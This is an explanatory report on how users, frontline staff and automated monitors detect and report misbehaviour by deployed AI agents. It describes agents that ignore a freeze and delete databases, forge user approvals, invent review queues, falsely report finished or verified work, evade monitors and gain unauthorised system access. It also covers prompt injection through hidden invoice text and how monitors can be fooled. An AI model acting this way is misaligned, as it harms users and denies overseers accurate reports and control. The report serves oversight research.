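# End users and frontline staff as detectors of misbehaviour by deployed AI agents

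## What agents, misbehaviour and reports are

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software, buy things online and process paperwork. Agents sometimes misbehave, which means that they do something the people they work for did not want and would have forbidden, or give those people a false account of what they did. The developers who train the models inside agents test them before release, but no test covers every office, hospital and software project where an agent may be used. Some misbehaviour is therefore first seen during use, by the people who set the task or have to work with the result. Whether those people notice it, whether they tell anyone, and whether telling someone changes the agent are separate questions, and the evidence on them comes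 from medicine, aviation and computer security as well as from AI.

### Agents and the people around them

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, repeating this until it has finished or needs a human, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. In the paper's example, an agent filing expenses for a business trip transcribes each photo of a receipt, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again. Four components produce this behaviour: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model, such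 as a rule never to submit a claim without confirmation; the tools, such as email or expense software; and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can access. A fault in any of them can produce the same incorrect expense claim.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, using four required properties rather than trying to settle the definition. The system must make consequential decisions with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps (in practice, at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change things in its environment, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. The last property isn't needed for studying how people notice misbehaviour, since an agent that only files expenses can still file false ones. The index's contrast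 between agents and chatbots matters more. A chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, while an agent can cause harm directly. A person using a chatbot's output has a chance to notice something odd before acting on it. With an agent, that person is either absent or sees the result only after the agent has acted, for example by sending a payment.

In the receipts case, the *developer* is the company that trained the model, the *deployer* is the employer that put the agent to work, and the *end user* is the employee who hands over the receipts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, because agents also hand work to other agents. Here, an end user is always a person, and can be someone who only receives the agent's output. *Frontline staff*, such as the accounts clerk who checks the claims, are employees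 who work beside the agent or deal with its results, whether or not they chose to use it.

Third parties, meaning the hotel or anyone else the agent's actions affect, are badly placed to report anything. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not, by default, tell end users or third parties that they are AI. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that the companies running an agent may be unable to see its downstream effects. A third party may therefore be the only one who knows that something happened, and may not know that an agent did it. The effects can be serious. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points to recent cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

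### One expense claim, four explanations

In an invented example, one night at a hotel cost 240 euros, the employer's cap is 200, and a clerk in accounts finds two charges of 120 euros where there should be one of 240.

The agent may have made an ordinary error, mistaking a two-page receipt with a subtotal of 120 euros on each page for two receipts. In that case it attempted the right task but got it wrong, and it would be odd to "forbid" a misreading. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts mistakes in a separate class because they involve no adversary, and says standard safety engineering, such as testing, should drastically reduce them.

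For example, an agent might respond to an expense system's rejection of a 240-euro charge by splitting the charge so that each half falls under the cap, then tell the employee that every receipt went through without trouble. Both the split, which the employee and employer would have forbidden, and the false summary are misbehaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the related term *misalignment* as an AI's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with people's intentions, values or norms. Misbehaviour concerns only what the agent did, whether or not a lasting propensity lay behind it. A clerk can sometimes see what the agent did but can't tell whether it has such a propensity.

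A third possibility is that the hotel's emailed invoice contained hidden text telling any AI that read it to enter the bill as two charges, so that nobody would query the price. This trick is called prompt injection, and the weakness that lets it work is a security vulnerability. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a real case, EchoLeak, in which a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that such cases need a different kind of report because security work protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, whereas safety work protects outsiders from the system. A security report therefore has to contain more about the attacker.

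Finally, the agent may have split the bill because the employee told it to. This is deliberate misuse. It is close to misbehaviour, because the employer would have forbidden this split too and might well think that a good agent should refuse. But the employee initiated the wrong and has a strong reason to hide it, so end users can't be relied on to report their own misuse.

The clerk sees the same two lines in every version. The differences would show up in the agent's activity log and its chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model generates before it acts. Ezell and colleagues note that developers and deployers may hold these records while users and other reporters have no access to them. A reporting channel should therefore not require people to give a diagnosis they cannot make. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a shared reporting form and sort reports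 by simpler questions, namely whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

### Flaw, incident, hazard, near miss

Longpre and colleagues also define the main terms in a table. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. It is the broadest term, and a flaw need not involve malice or have harmed anyone yet. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. *Vulnerability* has the same core definition as hazard, but is mostly used by security people rather than safety engineers. The table has no entry for a *near miss*, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim,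 2025) describes as an event that could have caused harm but did not.

In the office example, the flaw is the agent's tendency to split rejected charges, which exists even in weeks when nobody travels. Using that agent with an expense system that checks each line but never the total for a night creates a hazard. If the employer pays the split claim, that is an incident. If the employee reads the draft first and deletes the two lines, it is a near miss.

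Now suppose the clerk catches the claim after submission but before payment. No money has moved, but the agent has broken a company rule. Under the wording in Longpre and colleagues' table, this is an incident because a policy violation is enough. Wei and Heim would also call it an incident, because they include near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, reserves "incident" for actual harm and classes near misses as hazards.

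The definition of an incident determines what goes into a database and what the law requires anyone to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among the field's unsolved problems where to draw the line between an incident and a near miss, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. It notes that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) shows that security-critical sectors, by contrast, include near misses in their definitions of a reportable incident. That seems the better practice for early warning, because a near miss can reveal the same flaw as a harmful incident, but sooner.

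### From an observation to a change

A problem in one session leads to a change in the agent only if someone notices it, someone reports it, the report gets through triage, and someone acts on it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes what the three steps after noticing need: tools for collecting information and filing reports, filters that keep spurious reports from swamping useful ones, and ways to analyse and respond to large numbers of reports.

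To notice the extra charge, the employee has to open the claim and check it. Bengio and colleagues use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, and a reassuring summary can only encourage it. Software can also detect some problems. A *monitor* is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads an agent's activity and raises alerts. It won't catch everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, which found that humans, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them.

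After noticing the problem, the employee can fix the claim by merging the two lines by hand, without telling anyone. A report is an observation that reaches someone who can act on it, whether through a button, a form, a hotline, a public post or a regulator.

*Triage* is the sorting of reports by credibility, severity and who must act. Deciding who must act is difficult with agents, because the fault may be in any of the four components that Anthropic lists. If the harness lacked a rule about split charges, the employer can quickly add one. If the model tends to work around refusals wherever it meets them, the employer can patch its own deployment, but a general fix has to come from the developer, so the report must reach the developer too.

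Then somebody has to change an instruction, a permission or the model, or stop using the agent for that job; a reply to the clerk is not enough.

### The arithmetic of the first report

People notice only some misbehaviour and report only some of what they notice, so the share that gets reported is the product of the two rates. Suppose, using figures invented to keep the sums easy, that people notice 20% of the events in which an agent misbehaves and report 5% of those they notice. Then 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, so 1% of events lead to a report. Suppose also that the agent runs a million sessions a day.

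| The fault occurs in | Events per day | Reports per day | Average wait for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 day |
| 1 session in 1 million | 1 | 0.01 | 100 days |
| 1 session in 100 million | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 days |

If there are *N* sessions a day, the fault occurs in a share *p* of them, and a share *r* of those events yields a report, the average wait for a report is 1 / (*N* × *p* × *r*) days. A large number of users therefore exposes common faults quickly but rare ones hardly at all. If the fault is rare enough that the average wait is ten thousand days, that is about 27 years, which is longer than the product will be in use.

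Even very rare faults can still happen often enough to matter. With the same numbers, a fault that occurs once in 100 million sessions comes up every 100 days on average. Over a year, the chance that it happens at least once is about 97%, but the chance that anyone reports it is under 4%. That matters little if the fault is a mislabelled receipt, but the developer would want to know about a deleted patient record.

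Better reporting shortens the wait only up to a point. If half of those who notice the rarest fault in the table report it, instead of one in twenty, the wait falls from 10,000 days to 1,000. If everyone notices and reports it, the wait is still 100 days, because the fault has to occur before anyone can report it, and finding it sooner requires someone to look for it.

How often a fault occurs determines how long the first report takes, but not how many people the fault affects before then. If 1% of events lead to a report, the first report comes on average with the hundredth event, in every row of the table. That number falls only if people notice more of the events or report more of those they notice.

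People surely notice some faults more often than others, so the weakest assumption here is that they notice all faults equally often. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with access to a user's machine that changed the system until the computer no longer worked, which nobody would overlook. People are far less likely to notice when an agent gives a false account of its work. If they notice only 1% of such events, the fault in the first row yields one report per 2,000 events or so, which means a report every 20 days instead of every day.

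The example also assumes that all reports go to one place. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so one fault in a model can appear in many companies' products. If the million sessions were split evenly among ten deployers that don't share reports, each would hear about the most common fault once every ten days and might take it for a fluke.

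### Five answers

Proposals differ on who should detect misbehaviour and why they would report it. One is to rely on users and staff, who know what they asked for and see results that developers don't. Advocates of automated monitoring would rather have software read every session, because people will never read a million a day. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of faults within a stated scope, are based on the idea that skilled people will find rare faults if the reward justifies the search. Another proposal is confidential, blame-free reporting, modelled on aviation and medicine, where the reasoning is that people will describe what went wrong, including their own part, if nobody can use the report against them. Some would legally require companies to report misbehaviour, since they otherwise have reason to conceal it.

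A company could adopt all five, but they rest on different beliefs about whether people can tell that an agent is misbehaving, and whether those who can will report it without being paid, protected or compelled. They also differ on whether the people who receive the reports can handle them and turn them into a fix, and on whether training models on users' ratings corrects misbehaviour or teaches models to please the people who rate them. Finally, they differ on what reports are for. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from past failures and holding someone responsible for them, and find that few reporting systems manage both, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer what they know.

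## The case for relying on users and staff

The employee in the expense example knows that the hotel sent one bill, because the employee paid it. The agent's log may show only two charges, each under the cap. People want users and staff to do the detecting because whoever set the task knows what they asked for, while a developer reading the log has to guess. Users also use agents in situations that no tester imagined, and they see consequences that the log doesn't record.

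In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered hundreds of examples of AI misbehaviour that people had posted on the social network X. In one, Claude, working as a coding agent, generated a message approving the launch of a website, worded as if the user had written it. It launched the site, deleted files in the process, and then told the user that the approval had come from them. Someone reading the transcript later might well have believed that, but the user knew they had never typed the message. In another case, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user for months that their suggested edits to the online encyclopedia Grokipedia were in a review queue that did not exist, and supplied ticket numbers and waiting times. The conversation alone would look like ordinary customer service, but a user waiting for an edit to appear has a better chance of discovering that the queue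 isn't real.

Agents can misbehave in mundane situations that safety tests are unlikely to cover. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an Australian gym member whose personal agent, OpenClaw, removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. The user did not know about it at the time.

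Shaffer Shane and his co-authors at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, are the most prominent proponents of this view for AI agents. The think tank also runs the Loss of Control Observatory, a continuing count of such posts. Shane and his co-authors treat public posts as only one signal among several, however, and want experiments and developers' internal monitoring data to corroborate them.

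### How users find a fault together

Research on users as detectors predates today's agents. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos, Eslami and colleagues (2021) studied how users of search engines, social networks and similar services were already noticing harmful behaviour by these systems in ordinary use and investigating it themselves. Formal audits, in which experts test a system according to a plan, miss some serious problems that come to light only once the public is using the system. Shen and colleagues argue that users can find such problems whether or not they understand the algorithm.

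Twitter's photo cropping is a good example. In 2020 a user noticed that the site's automatic previews kept showing his own white face and cutting out a Black colleague's. Other users uploaded their own pairs of photographs, swapped the positions of the faces, and argued in public about whether skin colour or something else, such as contrast, explained the results. One odd preview is weak evidence, but many people varying one thing at a time get much closer to an experiment, and none of them needs to know how the cropping works. Twitter ran its own tests, found a bias, and in 2021 began showing photographs whole. According to Shen and colleagues, everyday audits tend to follow this pattern, moving from a first observation to publicity, then to guessing and testing, and sometimes to a remedy.

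Agents are harder for users to test. Anybody could upload two photographs to Twitter and see the result in seconds, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the files it can reach. Few people will set up a copy of their company's database to check another user's report that an agent deleted one. Agent users are therefore more likely to report similar incidents than to repeat each other's tests. These reports are weaker evidence about causes, but they still help to distinguish a pattern from a fluke.

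### Replit, July 2025

A single user is sometimes enough to detect an agent's misbehaviour. Replit's agent builds software from instructions in plain language, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of a community for business-software companies, spent about 100 hours using it to build an app around a database of business contacts, and posted about it on X. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he wrote on 17 July that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He also accused it of lying about a unit test, a small automatic check that a piece of code works.

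Lemkin had ordered a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. His company, SaaStr, says he gave it eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that wiped the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin found the data gone when he returned to the project after ordering the freeze. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results and acted without permission. It also told him, falsely, that no rollback to an earlier version was possible, and he recovered the data by hand.

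Lemkin could hardly miss the deletion, but he at first believed the agent's false statement about the rollback. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent if he had known what he had since learned. Masad, Replit's chief executive, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, so the statement may have been a confident guess rather than a lie, but Lemkin would not have been able to tell which it was.

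On 18 July Lemkin posted on X that the agent had deleted the whole database during a freeze, and on 20 July Masad acknowledged his posts and promised changes. The main one was to separate the development database from the live one, so that an agent experimenting on an app no longer works on customers' data. Replit also gave the agent the missing documentation, improved the restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin was also to receive compensation. The databases are still separate, and Replit's current documentation describes a production database that belongs only to the published app. Some of the agent's changes still reach it, however. If the agent deletes a table in the development database, the deletion carries over when the user next publishes.

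The failure to obey the freeze was harder to fix. After the changes, SaaStr judged that a planning mode would not truly enforce a freeze, and that every vibe-coding platform still had this problem.

The Stack was unimpressed, noting that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also thought "production" was a grand word for a pet project. Masad's reply confirms that the deletion happened and that Replit's design allowed it, but without the prompts it is unclear how far Lemkin's own instructions contributed.

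There are two better reasons for caution about the case. Software could have caught this too, since a command that wipes a live database during a freeze is very conspicuous. The case is therefore good evidence that a public report can produce a quick fix, but much weaker evidence that only a user could have noticed the problem. Lemkin also had an audience, and a clerk with few followers would probably have waited longer than two days to hear from the chief executive.

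### From three million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues wanted to know how many cases of this sort appear on X. They define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they count a wider class of "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. An agent that openly ignores an order to stop therefore counts. This wider class is close to what a user would call misbehaviour.

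The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock, surprise or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They required the image or link because they wanted a transcript of what the AI had done, which people usually post as a screenshot. A cheap language model then screened the posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts, including their images, and scored the strength and credibility of each post's evidence from 0 to 9. Finally, the researchers kept posts that scored at least 5, merged those about the same event, and read the highest-scoring incidents themselves.

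| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

The 183,420 posts that the abstract calls transcripts are those that passed a deliberately lenient filter, and only about one in 200 of them scored 5. The word "transcripts" makes them sound like stronger evidence than they are.

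A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is fairly minor or there is some doubt about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. About three quarters therefore only just met the threshold, and raising it to 6 would have cut the total to 182.

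The only 8 went to an agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python graphing library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not call for anything like this. Shambaugh, who was neither the agent's user nor on its deployer's staff, documented the episode on his own blog. Third parties are usually badly placed to report an agent, but they are better placed when it attacks them by name.

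Most of the harm in the collection was small or reversible. Among the exceptions, one agent deleted a company's infrastructure and two and a half years of students' submissions. Another was asked to clear a cache and instead emptied a user's entire D: drive, which held years of photographs.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by the same rules. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and their consensus. The model therefore rates posts about as an expert would. This doesn't show that the events happened as described, because the experts also had only the posts as evidence.

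Such reports are also rare, so even a low error rate could make many of them false. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 reports would be false. The researchers checked 52 posts, chosen to cover each kind of behaviour, which is far too few to rule out an error rate that low.

### Why the count rose

Incidents rose 4.9-fold over the study, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues use to measure how much people were discussing scheming, rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If people had merely been talking more about AI going wrong, incidents should have grown at roughly the same pace as these posts.

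That answers part of the objection. More incidents will also reach X if agents run more sessions. Nobody outside the companies knows the number of sessions, but it surely rose over a winter that included the launch of OpenClaw and several new coding models. Suppose it tripled, and that willingness to post rose 1.7-fold along with the general discussion. Posted incidents would then have risen 5.1-fold even if agents behaved no worse than before. The tripling is hypothetical, but the study's figures don't rule it out.

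The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. This could be because agents misbehaved more, or because users learned to post better evidence, such as full screenshots.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede nearly all of this. They list more capable models, wider use, changed reporting habits and a changed propensity to scheme as possible causes, and say they can't measure the propensity because they don't know how many times a model could have schemed but did not. They argue that the posts are still useful for proving that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, suggesting hypotheses for experiments, and revealing sudden spikes that deserve a closer look.

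User reports are strongest as evidence that a behaviour can occur. A genuine transcript of an agent getting around a block on deleting files shows that this can happen in real use, even if the person who posted it is not a typical user. Users also found a few behaviours that researchers had not been looking for. In several posts, a model treated a real request as a test in its written reasoning and adjusted its answer accordingly. Laboratory tests could not reveal this mistake, because a model that thought it was being tested there would be right.

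The transcript has to be genuine, and anyone can doctor a screenshot, though the researchers note that links to shared chats can't be doctored. They told the scoring model to discount jokes, promotions and posts without context, to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to assume a mundane error unless the evidence pointed elsewhere. They also compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which Britain's medicines regulator collects patients' reports of side effects but can't verify each one. The comparison is fair when the aim is to spot a pattern, but before a developer changes a product because of a single post, somebody should contact the person who wrote it.

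Self-selection is harder to answer. People who post about AI on X tend to work in technology or follow it keenly, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their data to under-represent healthcare, education and government. They rightly conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. Confidentiality may prevent professionals from sharing transcripts, and less technical users may not recognise odd behaviour when they see it. More posts from the same kinds of people would not correct this imbalance, so a hospital could learn little from the count about agents on its own wards.

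Users can also post only what they see. The researchers found no clear case of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning differs from whatever produced its answer, and they suspect that such cases are too subtle to notice outside experiments. They also accept that an agent's poor grasp of its instructions may explain the most harmful incidents better than scheming does. That weakens the case for calling these incidents scheming, but it matters less for reporting, because a user who has lost a drive full of photographs has something worth reporting whatever the cause.

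### The observatory's later counts

The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. By the time Eastern Eye reported the figures, the observatory had counted more than 1,600 incidents in 2026. Most caused no significant harm, but the observatory put a growing proportion in its higher severity classes because of how deceptive or misaligned the behaviour was.

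The earlier study recorded 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, and July's total was about the same. July therefore looks more like a recovery from June, which had around 150 incidents, than the leap described in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an entry of 29 August 2026 in its incident monitor. Unless the observatory has changed its method since the earlier study, the steep winter rise did not continue.

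Agents' rate of misbehaviour probably didn't halve between March and June. Viral stories, new releases and changes in people's interest in posting seem more likely to have caused a swing that large in the number of posts. If so, a spike in posts is a reason to read them, but it doesn't by itself show that agents are behaving worse.

The totals do show how much other collections miss. The OECD's monitor, which works from news articles, recorded the observatory's whole July count as one incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from all kinds of AI, added 148 entries in May, June and July. The observatory logged about twice that number in July alone, from a single social network. The two have different criteria, so the ratio means little, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found only a small fraction of their incidents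 in the database. They attribute this to the database's reliance on news coverage, which favours deaths and human drama over incidents such as a deleted folder.

### Posting in public as a reporting channel

Users can post on X without anyone's permission, and a post can reach other users before they run the same agent. Analysts can collect it within minutes, whereas an incident database may take weeks or months to add a case. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the X user lifeof_jer described how a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The user's stated reason for posting was that founders, engineers and reporters needed to know. A private report to either of the two vendors blamed in the post would not have reached those people.

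Outside researchers also benefit. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, which tests AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources and 18 from METR's own evaluations. METR believes most of the 24 public incidents happened in real use.

An agent's own account of its misbehaviour is weak evidence, but users like to ask for one and publish it as a "confession", as the title of lifeof_jer's post illustrates. Lemkin did so too, and many incidents in *Scheming in the wild* involve an agent that "admitted" something when its user confronted it. A model asked to explain a deletion will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has any access to the cause. The deleted files are evidence of what happened, and the apology adds very little. A developer would learn more from the agent's activity log, but it is usually too long for a screenshot.

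Public posts also aren't addressed to anyone in particular. Lemkin's post reached Masad, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues needed two language models to sift through about 3,800 posts for each one that scored 5 or more. A developer that wanted to learn from posts on X would need a similar system. Relying on users at this scale therefore requires software to read their posts, even if no software watches the agents.

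Staff have the most to lose by posting. Most of the people behind the observatory's 2026 cases were software developers using AI at work. They count as frontline staff, but they are unusual because they can follow an agent's commands line by line, and many work in a trade that discusses its tools in public. A nurse or an accounts clerk who posted a screenshot might publish a patient's record or a colleague's expenses. Even in software, an employer may keep the details to itself. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include the case of Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon's cloud-computing business was using internally. Kiro caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon's engineers presumably know how that happened, but the full details are still not public.

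## The case for relying on automated monitoring

Some argue that automated monitoring should detect most misbehaviour by AI agents, because software has none of an employee's reasons to keep quiet about it. Software can also check every session, including those that run overnight with nobody watching, and it checks the millionth as closely as the first.

In the earlier example of an agent that runs a million sessions a day, the first report of the rarest fault took 10,000 days on average. A monitor that flags 90% of events would cut that to about 111 days. It would usually catch the first or second event instead of the hundredth, which matters more to the people affected than the days saved.

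The drawback is false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary session in 10,000, it will raise 100 false alarms a day, or about 11,000 by the time it flags the rare fault once, and somebody has to review them. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but would also be less likely to catch the fault.

### Checking an agent's claims against its log

A monitor should do better than people at catching agents' false claims about their work. If an agent tells its user that all the tests passed, but the log contains no test run, a monitor that reads the log can flag the claim as unsupported.

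*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied this idea to 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own agents. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, read each transcript using written rules for two behaviours. "Overselling" meant leading the user to believe that the work was more complete or better checked than the transcript supported. "Monitor evasion" meant weakening review or monitoring without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. A second model argued against each severe rating before deciding whether to keep it. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion.

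In one session, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user sixteen questions and record the answers, but it was broken and returned sixteen blanks. The agent invented the answers and filed them as the user's decisions. The user noticed and wrote that they were confused about where the answers had come from. The log showed what had happened. The user could not have worked this out from the finished document.

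Another agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although it had no way to see the page. The judge could establish only that the agent had never checked, while the user could look at the sidebar and see whether the link was there. A monitor can use only what is in the log, and some relevant facts are on the user's screen or in the user's head.

The researchers tuned their rules mainly to avoid false positives in severe cases, so the judge may well have missed some real cases. Their figures also come from software work, where logs often record test results that a monitor can check an agent's claims against. A monitor has much less to check against when an agent summarises a patient's history.

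### OpenAI's internal monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. The monitor is an OpenAI model that reads what the agent saw and did, as well as its chain of thought. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI had run it for five months over tens of millions of sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, which went to safety and security staff for review, and many of those came from employees trying to provoke misbehaviour.

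A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read. It is also at most one alert per 10,000 sessions, whereas the judge in the SWE-chat study found severe overselling alone in nearly one session in 50. OpenAI's agents may behave better, but a gap of at least 180-fold more likely reflects differences in what each monitor was designed to detect and how severe a case had to be to count. Neither figure is therefore an overall rate of agent misbehaviour.

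OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others they had not reported. On the face of it, this is strong evidence for relying on automated monitoring, because the employees' reports added no new cases.

But the comparison covers only cases that somebody reported. If an agent misled both an employee and the monitor, the case appears in neither set, and the overlap between the two sets remains perfect.

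### Estimating what everybody missed

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a pond using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The method works for any two searches of the same population. If one search finds *a* cases, the other finds *b*, and *m* cases appear in both, the estimated total, including cases that neither search found, is *a* × *b* / *m*.

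Suppose staff report 20 cases of misbehaviour, a monitor correctly flags 100, and 15 cases appear on both lists. The monitor caught 15 of the 20 cases that staff reported, or 75%. If it also caught 75% of all cases, there were about 133 in total. The two lists together contain 105 different cases, so about 28 are on neither list.

Now suppose that all 20 of the staff's cases also appear on the monitor's list, as happened at OpenAI. The formula gives 20 × 100 / 20 = 100, which is the number the monitor flagged, so the estimate of cases that everyone missed is zero.

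That would work well if the two searches were independent, meaning that a case's chance of being on one list didn't depend on whether it was on the other. They almost certainly aren't, because a deleted database is obvious to both an employee and a monitor, while both can miss a plausible false statement. The next invented example has 200 cases, half obvious and half subtle.

| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | All cases |
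|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Staff reported | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Monitor flagged | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| On both lists | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| On neither list | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The monitor flagged 110 cases, including all 20 that staff reported, so the formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 110 / 20 = 110. The actual total was 200, and neither staff nor the monitor found the other 90. The method underestimates the total when staff and the monitor tend to find the same cases. It can also overestimate the total if users mostly catch what monitors miss, but a perfect overlap is no evidence of that.

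When staff have reported only a handful of cases, a monitor's perfect record on them is weak evidence that it reliably catches even the obvious cases. A monitor that catches only 75% of such cases has about a 6% chance of flagging ten out of ten.

A company can better estimate how much misbehaviour a monitor catches by planting examples among real sessions and counting how many it flags. This measures the monitor directly, but only on the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant. Staff reports are still useful because they can supply examples that nobody planned. If employees stopped reporting because they trusted the monitor, the company would lose one of its few independent checks on it.

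### METR's 44 incidents

METR's catalogue lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and METR concludes that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied". Of these incidents, 25 involved both deception and knowingly going beyond the task, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

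The five cases that users could miss even on a closer look are the best argument here for relying on automated monitoring rather than users. A user who checks the work carefully and finds nothing wrong has no reason to report anything, even though the log still contains the evidence.

The catalogue can't show how often monitoring succeeds, however, because METR could include only incidents that somebody had caught. METR selected the most interesting cheating attempts from its own evaluations. The public incidents came from developers' own publications, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared another two anonymously. If an agent did erase the evidence, the incident would be much less likely to reach any of these sources. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

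METR collected the incidents for a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR unusual access, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact non-public information about themselves. This is another reason to treat the 44 incidents as examples rather than a representative sample.

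METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that automated monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought that the models of the time would find it very hard to do the same, because they had to work through difficult tasks in writing, where a monitor could read their plans.

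METR's confidence depends on two assumptions that both failed in 2026: that somebody is running a monitor, and that a monitor which reads an agent's reasoning will correctly identify what the agent is doing.

### Anthropic searches its own records

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

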